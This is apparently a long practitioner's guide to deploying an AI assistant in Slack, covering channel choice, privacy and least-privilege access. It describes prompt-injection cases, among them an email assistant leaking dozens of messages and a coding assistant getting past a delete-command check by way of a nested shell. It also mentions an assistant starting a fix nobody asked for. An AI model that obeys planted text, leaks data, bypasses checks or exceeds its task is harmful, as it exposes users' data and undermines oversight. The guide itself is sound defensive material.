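One defence, a filter that removes suspicious text, cut the success rate of planted goals to 2.4%, but false statements about the current facts still worked 12.1% of the time. A policy on which tool calls the assistant may make left the average attack success rate at 15.4%, because the corrupted action generally used a tool that the task needed. The strictest defence tracks where each value came from and lets only trusted fields set values such as an amount. It lowered the average to 1.3%, but the assistant then completed only 13.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence.

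Results also depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Virtue AI, which sells AI security, used an automated attacker to refine each attempt in simulated versions of Slack, Gmail and other services. Hidden third-party instructions succeeded up to 55.7% of the time, and in about a quarter of attempts against even the most resistant product. Communication services were more vulnerable than financial ones. By contrast, Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, studied instructions that people had already placed on real web pages for AI systems to read. Across 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models. Newer models may do better than any of these, but a company that lets outsiders' text into a channel shouldn't rely on the model alone to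 resist such instructions.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Injected text can leak data only if the assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The programmer and writer Simon Willison collects cases of this combination, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". In January, Willison (2026) recorded a case involving Superhuman, an email product with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, text in one untrusted email caused the assistant to send an outsider the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical messages. Superhuman treated it as a high-priority incident and issued a fix.

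Taking away any one of the three prevents this kind of leak. In #support-intake, a connector to the customer database would supply the private data, and the web form supplies the untrusted text. The way out could be an email connector, an approved website, or the channel itself if outsiders can read it. The available settings affect different parts of the condition:

| Setting | Private data | Untrusted text | Way to send data out |
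|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict who may instruct | No change | Assistant can still read it | No change |
| Turn off automatic replies | No change | Still readable, but less likely to start work | No change |
| Move the form's posts to a channel without the assistant | No change | Removes the form, if search can't reach it | No change |
| Limit search to the assistant's own channels | Removes messages in other public channels | Removes text from those channels | No change |
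| Detach the customer database | Removes customer records | No change | No change |
| Keep outsiders out of the channel | No change | Removes their own posts | Stops them reading answers there |
| Block traffic to unapproved websites | No change | No change to the channel's posts | Leaves only approved destinations |

The two settings that govern instructions don't remove the untrusted text, the private data or the assistant's way to send data out. They make the assistant less likely to act on untrusted text, which helps, but less than removing one of the three would. The simplest fix for #support-intake is usually to move the form's posts to another channel, but if that channel is public, workspace search may still return the complaints. If the assistant's whole job is sorting complaints, the untrusted text has to stay, so the company should remove the private data or the way to send it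 out.

The condition covers only leaks. An assistant that can issue refunds or delete records can do damage without sending any data out, as the inflated refund shows.

### The Slack AI notice and the Tego AI dispute

On 20 August 2024, a security researcher publicly reported a problem with Slack AI, Slack's own AI features. Slack (2024) said that under "very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the same workspace could phish other users for certain data. Slack patched the problem the same day and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Such an attack would have come from someone already inside the workspace, where a company is least likely to think of a message as untrusted.

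Tego AI (2026), a company that sells security controls for AI assistants, claimed in July that Claude Tag could mistake automated posts for requests from a person. It said that in its demonstration the assistant retrieved internal information, published it in Slack and then deleted the original. According to Tego AI's press release, Anthropic classed the report as "informative" and disputed that bot messages start Claude Tag sessions under the default configuration. The reply, as reported there, does not address other configurations.

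By contrast, Pluto Security reports in *Inside Claude Tag* that Claude Tag refused every injection it tried, including those in Slack messages. This result deserves some weight because Pluto is also a security vendor, and security vendors have more to gain from finding a flaw than from finding none. It doesn't refute Tego AI's finding, because a model can refuse the injections in one set of tests and still accept a request that another setup presents as coming from a person.

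According to Anthropic's November documentation, Claude never replies to posts from bots, apps or Slack workflows in channels shared with another company, even if they mention it, though it still reads them as context. A company can check how its internal channels are configured by having a workflow post a harmless question there and seeing whether the assistant answers.

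## Which channels the assistant may join

The simplest way to protect #support-intake from text planted by customers was to move the web form's posts to a channel without the assistant. The choice of channels also determines who reads the assistant's answers, whose conversations it learns from and what it may later repeat elsewhere. It helps to treat each channel as an audience of particular people who came together for a purpose and write with each other in mind.

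### What people expect when they post

The best-known form of this idea is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) is about public surveillance, but the theory applies easily to an office. Sharing information respects privacy as long as it follows the norms of the setting in which somebody first revealed that information. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) separates norms of appropriateness, about what people may reveal in a setting, from norms of distribution, about where the information may go next. For example, patients tell a doctor about their health but have no reason to mention their salary, and the doctor may pass the diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

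*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study of office assistants, lists the five parameters that describe any movement of information: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it is shared.

Suppose Sam writes in #launch-week that he'll miss Thursday's rehearsal because of a hospital appointment, and the team moves the rehearsal. A week later, someone in #sales asks why the date changed. The assistant finds Sam's message and mentions his appointment. The information is still about Sam's health, but it has a new sender and new recipients, and his reason for sharing it no longer applies. A considerate colleague would have said that the date didn't suit everyone.

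If #launch-week is public, no permission failed here. Everyone in #sales could have found the message, so it passes the earlier test that every reader may see the material. Slack gave a similar answer in 2024, when security researchers challenged it about what its own AI could find. It replied that all members can search for and view messages in public channels, whether or not they have joined, and that this is intended (the reply is on Willison's blog, 2026). Slack is correct about permissions, but as Zimmer says of Nissenbaum's theory, being in a public place doesn't mean that anything goes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly notes that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

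A weakness of the theory is that nobody writes these norms down, and colleagues may disagree about them. They may disagree less than expected. When Fu and colleagues asked people to check which items in their test cases were too sensitive to pass on, agreement with the intended labels ranged from 82.5% to 95.0%. However, the test cases were meant to be clear, and real cases often aren't.

### How well models judge an audience

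The list of channels matters more because the model can't yet be relied on to choose what to share as a considerate colleague would. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) generated 562 workplace conversations among teams of twenty. In each, a model speaks for one employee, has notes on that person's private circumstances and answers a colleague's question in front of the group. Even with a note saying which participants shouldn't learn the sensitive part, GPT-5.5 disclosed it in 26.7% of group conversations, compared with 14.2% when only one colleague would read the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 23.5% and 9.9%.

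Without the note, GPT-5.5 leaked information in 49.0% of conversations. The strictest privacy instruction reduced that to 9.3%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82.0% to 65.8%. The researchers separately tested whether the models knew who was present and who should know what. In many of the stronger models' leaks, the model passed this test but still disclosed the information, so better reasoning about the audience may not be enough to prevent leaks. The conversations were synthetic, and the assistant worked for one person, a setup closer to Claude Tag with someone's personal connectors than to its ordinary work in a channel.

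Fu and colleagues simulated 125 office tasks and found at least one improper disclosure in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model. The models generally leaked less to people outside the company than to people inside it. A company that worries only about guests and customers may therefore overlook the greater risk of leaks to its own employees.

*Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen assistants that operate a computer screen. Twelve of them disclosed out-of-context information in more than half of the scenarios. Three light interventions cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and also made the assistants more useful. I wouldn't base a channel policy on these interventions, because leakage started so high that many leaks would remain. It's safer to keep the assistant from seeing information it shouldn't repeat.

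### Joining, reading, searching and remembering

Saying that an assistant is "in" a channel runs together four powers that an administrator can often control separately. A member receives new messages and can post. Reading history means going back to messages from before it joined. Searching finds messages in other channels by keyword, and remembering means keeping notes for later tasks. Claude Tag handles them as follows, assuming for the last two columns that an administrator has let it answer there with limited access:

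| Power | Public channel | Private channel | Channel with a guest | Externally shared channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any member can add it, and a name pattern can too | Needs an invitation | Stays silent by default | Stays silent by default |
| Reading history | Yes, once added | Yes, once added | This channel only | This channel only |
| Searching elsewhere | Public channels | Public channels | Off | Off |
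| Remembering | Reads and writes channel notes and workspace notes | Reads both, writes only channel notes | None | None |

According to Anthropic, when someone first invites Claude to a channel, it reads the channel's history and suggests tasks it could take on. An invitation in November can therefore give Claude access to messages from March, including some from people who have since left and never knew an assistant would read them.

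The assistant's search never covers private channels. An administrator who limits search to channels the assistant has joined should check for exceptions, because a channel's own setting overrides the workspace's, whether it is wider or narrower. Anthropic advises most organisations to leave the wider search on, since a narrower one misses context that teams expect the assistant to have. That advice is reasonable for product decisions, but much less so for personal information such as a colleague's hospital appointment.

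Claude carries facts between channels even when nobody searches for them, because it reads its workspace notes in every channel. In July, Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* said that if a private channel became public, new sessions would no longer read the notes from its private period. By November, Anthropic had reversed this, so the notes now stay with the channel and Claude keeps using them. A team that wants to make a private channel public should therefore clear its notes first or start a new channel instead.

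*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) tested memory systems on 80,299 messages from 50 real group chats. The best system recalled facts almost as well as a model given the full history, but did much worse than that model at using them to help the group, especially where members had contradicted each other. If the assistant joins a channel where decisions change weekly, someone needs to remove outdated notes from its memory.

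Claude can also post in other public channels it belongs to. Someone in #team-eng can ask it to post a summary in #announcements, and a line below the message names the source and the person who asked. Anthropic restricts the destinations, and the line makes a misplaced message easy to trace, but by then the wider audience has read it. Some transfers don't need a request. ITPro's *Meet Claude Tag, Anthropic’s new AI teammate that works in Slack* quotes Anthropic's launch description of an "ambient" mode, in which Claude raises relevant information from across its channels.

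### When outsiders are present

Under the default setting, Restrict, Claude stops answering and posts a short notice if the venue's events manager joins #launch-week as a guest. An administrator can choose Channel only instead, but only an Owner can choose Full access. Guests can still read what Claude posts under all three settings.

The "Channel only" setting turns off memory (including the channel's own notes), skills, code repositories, hosted web pages, and any connectors or instructions that the channel inherits from the workspace. Connectors that an administrator attached directly to the channel keep working. If #launch-week inherits its Drive connector from the workspace, Claude loses access to the launch plan when the events manager arrives, but if an administrator attached Drive to the channel itself, Claude keeps that access and she can ask Claude how much the team has budgeted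 for the venue.

Guests can ask Claude questions but can't approve its requests for permission or stop its work. An ongoing conversation starts over with the reduced access the next time a member writes in it. Full access restores the inherited connectors but not workspace search, which makes it hard to justify for a channel that includes a supplier.

In an externally shared channel, Full access gives no more access than Channel only. Claude can't run routines there, including those members set up before the channel was shared. People from the other company can use connectors attached directly to the channel, and Anthropic tells administrators to check for these before sharing it.

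One setting governs both kinds of channel, so an administrator who chooses Channel only for the whole workspace, perhaps to help a few contractors, also turns Claude on in channels shared with customers. It's better to change the setting on the page of the one channel that needs it. Each company's settings apply only to its own Claude, so keeping yours out of a shared channel doesn't stop a customer's assistant from reading what your staff write there.

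### Ways of choosing channels

If no one sets a rule, Claude will join channels by invitation in most workspaces. Any member can add it to a channel that lets them add people, and the people doing the work often know best where it would help. But the person inviting it may not own the channel or know who reads it. Members can also add Claude by pressing a button on a channel it suggests, or by approving a message it drafted for a public channel. In those cases, according to Anthropic, Slack's audit log shows the Claude app joining with no inviter, so administrators can't tell from that log who added it.

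To limit Claude to a list of permitted channels, the administrator turns it off everywhere, clears any workspace or channel settings that would override this, and turns it on in the chosen channels. If someone invites it anywhere else, it stays silent. The list doesn't cover one-to-one DMs, and channels with outsiders also need the guest setting. Some organisations have only a single on-off switch, so they can't make such a list and have to rely on blocking names.

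Blocked name patterns keep Claude from reading or responding in any channel whose name matches, even after an invitation. They are useful for channels that don't exist yet, but they work only if people name those channels to fit the pattern. Anthropic's example, \*-confidential-\*, matches #deal-confidential-notes but not #deal-confidential, which has no hyphen after "confidential". A company that uses patterns should test them against its real channel names and treat them as a backup to the list.

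Automatic joining uses the same kind of pattern to add Claude to public channels as people create or rename them. With inc-\*, the assistant joins every new incident channel immediately. An administrator can also attach connectors to the pattern, so that every matching channel gets them. In a workspace where anyone may create channels, an employee who names one #inc-lunch could then get the assistant and access to everything the incident team's connectors reach. Workspaces that attach connectors to a pattern therefore need to limit who can create or rename channels. It is safer to use patterns only to add the assistant.

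Slack has its own restriction for Enterprise organisations, set under "AI use" in a channel's settings. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists* describes how the setting affects search answers, canvas content and Slackbot responses, which are all Slack's own features. It does not mention other companies' assistants, so it would be unwise to rely on the setting to keep Claude out.

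Code channels avoid part of the problem because each one is opened for a single task, with a clear job and audience. Slack doesn't let anyone open one from an externally shared channel. By default, a code channel is as public or private as the channel it came from, but the person or the assistant can choose differently. It also stays searchable after it closes. If someone in a public channel asks for a fix to a security hole, the whole discussion may remain open to every employee for as long as Slack keeps it, so work like that should start in a private channel.

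### Openness and its limits

Shopify, the e-commerce company, went further than most toward openness. Its assistant, River, works in public Slack channels and declines direct messages, suggesting that the person open a public channel instead. *Learning on the Shop floor* (Lütke, 2026), a post by the chief executive to his staff, compares this with his apprenticeship in Germany, where he learned to program by watching older colleagues. He uses the word *Lehrwerkstatt*, a teaching workshop. For example, a support engineer sees a backend engineer get River to find the right log query, and does the same the next day. More than a hundred people follow Lütke's own channel, #tobi_river, where they add context and help with reviews.

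In the thirty days before the post, 5,938 employees used River in 4,450 channels. This ratio of about three channels for every four people suggests that many of the channels are, like Lütke's, one person's workspace that others can read. Willison compares this to the early years of Midjourney, an image generator whose users had to type their prompts in public chat channels and so learned techniques from each other.

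Lütke also reports that Shopify went from merging 36% of River's proposed code changes to merging 77% in two months, without changing the model. He credits people who watched River get stuck and wrote down the information it needed. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group, and some of the gain may not depend on openness among colleagues. In *under the river*, Shopify's engineers say that the company looks for patterns in the transcripts and uses them to update River's instructions. A company could do that with private transcripts too, if its staff agreed.

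Lütke admits that asking for help feels different when the whole company can see the question, and usage figures leave out people who decided not to ask. River can also query Shopify's data warehouse, so a public-only rule is safe only if every employee is allowed to see the results. That may be workable for source code in a company that shares most of it, but it can't work for a grievance or an unannounced merger, where the people involved rely on few others knowing.

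Members of a finance team can learn from each other's requests in a private channel, so learning by watching doesn't require the whole company to watch. Lütke's real objection is to people using the assistant alone in a private window, and for shared work he's probably right.

### Five questions for each channel

Before the assistant joins a channel, somebody should be able to answer these:

- What job will it do here? One sentence is enough, such as "sort new complaints by product".
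- Who reads the channel now, and who could join and scroll back?
- Who writes in it, counting forms, bots, guests and other companies?
- What will the assistant remember from it, and where else will it use those notes?
- Who owns the channel and will check its members, its notes and the assistant's work?

If nobody can name the job or the owner, the assistant does not join the channel. Problems with readers, writers or memory can often be fixed by changing a setting or moving the job to a different channel. The six channels below are invented, but most companies have similar ones.

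Nina owns #support-intake, which is for sorting complaints. Her team reads the channel, but customers write in it through the form. If the channel is public, Claude could save something a customer wrote as a workspace note and then read that note in every other channel. Making the channel private prevents this, so Claude may join once the channel is private, provided it answers only when somebody mentions it and has no access to customer records.

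#all-company fails at the job. Everyone reads it, mostly for announcements, and an assistant that joins in will interrupt thousands of people. Employees who want help with company policy can have a separate #ask-claude. Keeping Claude out of #all-company also means that nobody in another channel can have it post a summary there. Its search can still find the announcements, so little is lost.

The assistant should stay out of the private channel #hr-cases, even though its only three readers all work in HR. The people discussed there aren't members and can't object. Owners of the company's Claude account can view the notes that Claude keeps for any channel, so an IT manager with that role could read about a colleague's illness. A blocked pattern such as hr-cases\* would keep the assistant out if someone invited it by mistake. The assistant can still help draft leave policies in an HR channel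 that contains no cases.

In #northwind-shared, which the company shares with a customer, Claude should stay silent, as it does by default, until it has a job that serves both sides, such as answering how-to questions from published product guides. The account manager, as owner, could then request "Channel only" for that channel, with the guides as the only connector. The customer can ask for anything the connector reaches, so it should reach only material the company would give them anyway. Claude will remember nothing between conversations, which is inconvenient but removes one of the five questions.

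A monitoring service fills #site-alerts with automatic messages, some of which quote text that outsiders typed. Claude can read these messages without being mentioned, but it is poorly suited to monitoring the channel because, according to Anthropic, it stops reading a channel's top-level messages after about a hundred have arrived since it last posted there, until someone mentions it. It is better to leave Claude out of #site-alerts and add it to #incidents, where an engineer who has read an alert can share it and ask for help. A standing channel also suits a list of permitted channels. Under such a list, Claude won't automatically join new incident channels, so a team that opened one during an outage would have to find an administrator to add it.

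#release is the easiest of the six. Engineers, and a bot that reports test results, write about what is going into the next version of the software, and the release manager owns it. The assistant can list the merged changes, draft release notes and chase open items. Its notes will be about conventions and dates, which other teams can safely learn. It may join, and larger tasks can have code channels of their own. Whether it may actually release anything is a separate decision.

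### After the pilot

Of these, #release would make a good pilot, since its readers can judge the work and little in it is confidential. The owner should read every thread for the first few weeks and regularly ask Claude what it remembers. The assistant can join a second channel once it has done its stated job in #release, its notes contain nothing that would embarrass anyone elsewhere, and the new channel has an owner who can answer the five questions. Enthusiasm in the pilot channel isn't enough, because even a good record in #release is almost no evidence of how the assistant would behave in #northwind-shared.

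About once a week, Claude also sends channel suggestions to the person who connected the workspace. It bases them on public channels' names, topics and purposes, and on what it finds by searching those channels. This information doesn't show whether a channel has an owner who wants the assistant. The recipient can turn the suggestions off, and probably should during a pilot.

The assistant should leave the channel when its job ends or when its owner leaves without a successor. The decision to let it stay should also be reviewed when the audience changes because a guest arrives, two teams merge their channels, or a private channel goes public. If the assistant repeats something in the wrong place, the owner should remove the assistant before investigating.

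Removing Claude from a channel with the /remove command stops it from reading and posting there. Its notes and routines for the channel are kept and return if anyone invites it back, so /remove suits a pause. If a bad note caused the trouble, an Owner can delete that note from Claude's memory files, or anyone in the channel can tell Claude to forget the note once Claude is back. For a clean start, an administrator can delete the channel's entry in Claude's settings, which erases the channel's sessions, notes, routines and published pages. Anthropic warns that where Claude is on for the whole workspace, /remove has to come before this deletion, because otherwise Claude keeps answering in the channel with the workspace's access.

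## Limiting tools and data to a defined job

Whether an assistant in #release can release anything depends on which systems an administrator connects to the channel and what the assistant's accounts in those systems allow. The usual rule for these choices is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access the job requires.

### When a program chooses its own steps

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that narrow access limits the damage from an accident or mistake, and that investigators have fewer programs to check if somebody misuses a privilege.

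The rule is fairly easy to follow with an ordinary program. Payroll software reads hours and writes payments in an order that a programmer fixed, so an administrator can work out in advance what access it needs. An assistant run by a language model chooses its steps after reading the request, and it may choose differently next time. When Leo asked why the checkout page was slow, the assistant also started on a fix, which nobody could have predicted from his request.

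*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule to this situation. It defines T_q as the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request q, and counts any action outside T_q as privilege escalation, even if the assistant's account permits it. By this definition, reading the code was part of Leo's task, but opening a pull request was an escalation, even if it was helpful.

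As the researchers acknowledge, T_q is often unknown in advance, so an administrator can't grant exactly T_q for each request and has to make one grant, G, that covers every task in the job. During any single task, the assistant therefore holds some access it doesn't need, G ∖ T_q. A narrow job keeps this surplus small. An assistant that both sorts complaints and issues refunds, for example, can pay out money while it reads every complaint.

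### Instructions and enforced limits

An administrator could write "never delete a ticket" in the channel's instructions. Claude would usually comply, but the ticket system would still accept a deletion from it. Anthropic describes such instructions as "guidance, not an enforced guardrail" and tells administrators to block actions with access controls. These controls are enforced outside the model. If the assistant's account has no right to delete tickets, the ticket system rejects the request whatever led Claude to make it, including a misread message or a planted instruction.

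By default, anyone in a channel who belongs to the company's Claude organisation can rewrite that channel's instructions, although an administrator can block this. They need an administrative role to change the channel's credentials or code repositories.

Some rules, such as those for the tone of a reply or the right category for a complaint about late delivery, have to be instructions because no permission setting can express them. An instruction is enough if breaking the rule would only produce a worse draft, but the company needs an enforced limit if breaking it would lose data or let a mistake reach a customer.

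### From a job description to a list of grants

To turn a job into grants, an administrator can work through five steps with the person who owns the channel:

1. Write the job in one sentence and list its tasks.
2. Name the records each task needs.
3. Choose a verb for each record: read, draft, change, delete or send.
4. Strike out every record and verb that no task uses.
5. Decide which system will enforce each refusal, and test it.

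The verbs matter because the actions they name have different consequences. A draft has no effect until a person uses it. People can usually reverse a change if the system keeps a history. A deletion may be permanent, and nobody can recall a message that a customer has read.

Suppose Nina's company keeps complaints as numbered tickets in a help desk, which is software for handling customer requests. She wants the assistant in her team's private channel to "sort new support tickets by product and urgency, and draft replies for the team to send". That job has four tasks: read a new ticket, choose its category and urgency, find the relevant help article, and write a draft. The records it needs are the tickets in the support queue, the list of categories and the published help articles.

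The customer database isn't among them. Some drafts would be better if the assistant knew which plan the customer pays for, but Nina's staff can look that up when they review the draft. If they have to do this constantly, she can ask for access to that one field rather than the whole database.

Limiting which actions an assistant can take is harder than limiting which records it can access. For example, if the help desk uses the same operation for internal notes and customer replies, an assistant with permission to save a draft as an internal note can also reply to the customer. In that case, the assistant should post its drafts in the Slack thread for someone to copy into the help desk. This is slower, but it keeps drafting separate from sending.

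Changing a ticket's category can also trigger other actions. If the help desk automatically emails the customer whenever a ticket moves to "refund", an assistant that can change the category can trigger that email. Nina could add two fields, "suggested category" and "suggested urgency", which no automatic rule uses, and let the assistant write only to those. If her help desk can't restrict an account to particular fields, the assistant's account should be read-only and its suggestions can go in the thread too.

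| Record | Granted | Refused | Test of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets in the support queue | Read; change the two suggestion fields | Change other fields, close, delete | Try to delete a dummy ticket. The help desk reports a permission error and the ticket remains. |
| Tickets in other queues, such as legal complaints | Nothing | Read | Request a dummy legal ticket by number. The help desk returns no text. |
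| Replies to customers | Draft in the thread | Send | Try to answer a dummy ticket that carries the tester's own address. No message arrives. |
| Published help articles | Read | Change, delete | Try to edit a test article. The help desk rejects the edit. |
| Customer and billing records | Nothing | All five verbs | Ask for a test customer's plan. Claude can't get it, and the channel's access list shows no connector for it. |
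| Other websites | Nothing | Read, send | Try to open a page on a test site. The network log records a denial and the site records no visit. |

The last row matters because it closes off the ways to send data out. The assistant can't do this job without reading text from strangers, and it also reads customers' names and complaints, so the other two conditions for a data leak are already present.

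If Claude declines a request during a test, that shows only how the model behaved on that occasion. In July, Pluto Security had Claude try to reach a web page that Pluto controlled and no administrator had allowed. The request left Claude's sandbox, the network layer blocked it, and Anthropic's log recorded a policy denial. In another attempt, Claude refused to contact a callback address, so there was no request to block and only the first attempt tested the network rule.

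The cleanest test of an account's permissions is to try the forbidden operations directly with its key, without going through Claude. Whoever creates the key should do this before storing it in Claude Tag, which never displays a saved credential again. They should also try a permitted operation, because an expired key fails at everything and would therefore seem to be correctly restricted.

### Other routes to the same result

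Nina's "refund" rule is an example of a wider problem, where a company blocks one way of doing something but leaves another open. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in three coding assistants: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file. For each of 13 configurations, they worked out which outcomes were possible and the smallest group of participants that could cause each one. A participant could be the assistant, its user or a second AI model acting as a reviewer.

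OpenCode's Plan mode switches off the assistant's ordinary file editor but still lets it run commands, which can edit files. As a result, the assistant could bring about the same 537 outcomes without anyone else's involvement in Plan mode as in the normal Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

Codex showed a different pattern. Its Full Access mode made 599 outcomes possible, against 597 in the two modes that involve a reviewer, so the name suggests a larger difference in reach than the researchers found. The real difference was in who had to agree. In the reviewed modes, 279 outcomes needed both the assistant and a reviewer, which gives an average of 1.467 participants per outcome:

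(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467

In Full Access, the assistant could do everything alone.

Chen and colleagues also found that Codex could bypass its check on dangerous delete commands by opening a permitted command shell and passing the command into it, where the check didn't run again. Inside the project folder, the command could then run without a reviewer. The bypass didn't help outside the folder, because Codex's sandbox restricted what any command could touch. The sandbox still worked after the check had failed, which is the best reason to put Nina's refusals in the help desk account rather than in a filter on Claude's requests.

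The study measured what an assistant could do, but not how often it would do it. It covered particular versions of coding tools, not chat assistants. The researchers reported the command problems privately to OpenAI and OpenCode in September, and don't claim that either has confirmed them. Nina can still apply the method by asking, for each refusal in her table, what else in the channel could produce the same result. For instance, an automation service with its own help desk key would let the assistant delete tickets even though the assistant's own account can't.

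### Setting the limits in Claude Tag

Claude Tag groups access into bundles. A bundle is a named set of connectors, code repositories, allowed websites, plugins and instructions for one kind of work, such as support triage (Anthropic's example). Nina's administrator can create a bundle, add the help desk connector, narrow it, and then attach the bundle to her channel. A new bundle doesn't apply anywhere until someone chooses where.

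Adding the same connector from the general Connectors tab has the opposite effect. According to Anthropic, the first credential added there for a service is on in every workspace and channel as soon as the administrator saves it. If the administrator plans to restrict it afterwards, everyone has access until then. In July, Pluto Security noticed that the setup dialog also defaulted to broad access, with the option "Whole workspace (Recommended)".

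Inherited access is easy to miss. If the company has connected its data warehouse everywhere, Nina's channel has it too, although her bundle doesn't list it. Removing the bundle from the channel doesn't remove this access, so the administrator has to disconnect the warehouse at the wider level and attach it only where people need it. The channel's settings page is a better record of its access than the bundle because it lists everything available in the channel and where each item comes from.

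If two credentials cover the same service, Anthropic says that Claude uses the one attached at the narrower level and doesn't try the other if the service refuses it. A read-only key on a channel can therefore override a more powerful one on the workspace. Repositories and plugins from different levels are combined instead, so granting "all repositories" at the top level gives every channel below access to them.

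#### Keys the model never holds

Suppose the assistant needs to fetch ticket 4127. The code that makes the request runs in the thread's sandbox, which doesn't contain the help desk key. If the request matches one of the administrator's rules, Agent Proxy, the network checkpoint, takes the key from a separate store and attaches it as the request leaves. The ticket comes back to the sandbox without the key.

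A planted instruction therefore can't make Claude post the key in a channel, because Claude doesn't have it. The instruction could still get Claude to misuse the key, since any request that matches the rules goes through with the key attached. Other limits have to deal with that misuse.

#### Host, path and method

The first of those limits is the host, the server that may receive a credential. An administrator can narrow access further by path, the part of the address that identifies a function such as tickets or users, and by method, the type of web request. GET normally fetches data and DELETE removes it, so a rule that allows GET but not DELETE is roughly equivalent to "read" access.

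HTTP methods only roughly separate reading from writing. Anthropic notes that copying a code repository can require POST requests, although POST is also the usual method for creating something. Path rules are imprecise too, because they limit which functions Claude can call but not which records come back. If the account can see both support tickets and legal complaints, a rule that allows the tickets path would let Claude retrieve both.

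Claude Tag has no setting to limit access to particular folders, pages or projects, so the administrator has to restrict the account Claude uses. For Google Drive, that means creating a user for Claude and sharing only the folders it needs. Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools* warns that a Google key with "domain-wide delegation" can act as any employee unless an administrator restricts it to a single account.

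The same guide recommends read access for documents, data warehouses, monitoring and sales systems, and read and write access for code and issue tracking. These are reasonable upper limits, but they are set by type of software rather than by job. An administrator who treated Nina's help desk as an issue tracker would give the assistant write access to whole tickets when it needs only two fields.

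Agent Proxy checks the channel's credentials first and then the workspace's. If the channel's key allows only GET requests and the workspace has a more powerful key for the same help desk, the administrator should test that a DELETE request from the channel doesn't go through on the workspace's key. Removing the more powerful key from the workspace makes this test unnecessary.

#### Outbound traffic

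The sandbox can reach an outside host only if one of three things allows it: a connector for that host, a domain entry that permits traffic without a credential, or the network setting of the environment, which is the computing setup that the channel's sessions run in. Any one of them is enough, so an administrator who checks only the domain entries can miss access allowed by a connector or the network setting.

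New domain entries are read-only, but a read-only request can still send information out in its web address. With an entry of \*, which stands for every host, a planted instruction could cause the assistant to send a customer's name to an attacker's site this way. A channel that handles private data shouldn't have a \* entry.

A new environment also starts with access to common software download sites and other developer hosts. Nina's assistant doesn't install software, so its environment can use the "No access" level that Anthropic mentions. The help desk connector would still work because the connector itself allows the help desk's host.

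GitHub requests and web searches follow other rules. GitHub requests pass through a separate proxy that limits Claude to the repositories an administrator has granted, though Claude may still be able to copy public ones. Web searches run on Anthropic's servers, so blocking a site doesn't keep its text out of search results. Pluto Security doesn't consider an ordinary search a way to leak data, but it advises customers to assume that material from the open web can get in.

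These settings have changed quickly. According to Pluto Security's July guide, a bare \* requires an organisation-wide switch, and removing a connection doesn't affect threads already running. By November, an administrator could enter \* as an ordinary domain entry, and edits to a credential reached existing threads within about a minute. Readers using a summer guide should check it against the current documentation and repeat the refusal tests after a major update.

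### Rules that follow the data

Agent Proxy's rules cover a request's channel, destination and method, but not whether the text inside the request began as a customer's complaint. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which tracks this kind of history. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every action and neither users nor programs can override it. Administrators label each assistant, tool and database, for example by how sensitive it is. SEAgent records how information moves between them, and the policy can allow a step, block it or require a prompt to the user.

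The researchers illustrate the problem with a smart home where guests can leave messages but only the owner may open the front door. The owner asks the assistant to read the messages, and one contains an instruction to open the door. The attack remained practical against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist planted instructions. Nina's channel has the same structure, with customers in place of guests.

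None of the attacks in two standard sets succeeded against SEAgent. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected assistant, while IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps tools apart, lost up to 34% in task success. The strictest defence that Zhang and colleagues tested, which also tracked where values came from, kept the assistant from finishing most of its ordinary tasks. The two teams used different defences and tests, so a buyer shouldn't assume that either result would hold in a team channel.

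SEAgent's tests also left out the common case in which an assistant oversteps without an attacker prompting it. The researchers assumed this didn't happen, but no attacker was involved when Claude added a fix to Leo's request.

Companies can get a crude version of the same protection by separating channels. Pluto Security recommends one channel for reading and summarising and another for work that changes things. If customers' text never enters the channel with the powerful tools, nobody has to track it there. The separation fails if someone pastes a customer's complaint into the second channel, or if Claude brings the text in through its search or notes.

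### How much access to begin with

Anthropic argues for generous access on the grounds that connected systems make each other more useful. In its June post, it says it found this when running Claude Tag internally. For example, to explain why a page is slow, the assistant may need the ticket that reported it, the record of the latest release and the error rate, which are in three different systems. If any one is missing, the assistant may be unable to explain the problem.

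The observation is plausible, but the post gives no figures. The teams that Anthropic says benefit most from giving an assistant generous access may also be the most enthusiastic, or have the work that suits an assistant best, and would then have done well with less access. The argument is also mainly about reading data. An assistant can combine a ticket, a release and an error rate without permission to change any of them, so the argument supports several read-only connectors far better than broad write access.

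Even read-only access is risky when it is broad, because combinations of data that help the team can also help an attacker. Access to customer complaints or to the product plan might be acceptable alone, but an assistant with both could tell a curious reader which unannounced feature a named customer is waiting for.

Anthropic's more cautious advice, to start small and add one grant at a time, is better for a new installation. People usually notice a missing permission quickly. When the network blocks a request, Claude names the host in the thread, and an administrator can allow it within about a minute. An unnecessary permission causes no error, so nobody has a reason to look for it until something goes wrong.

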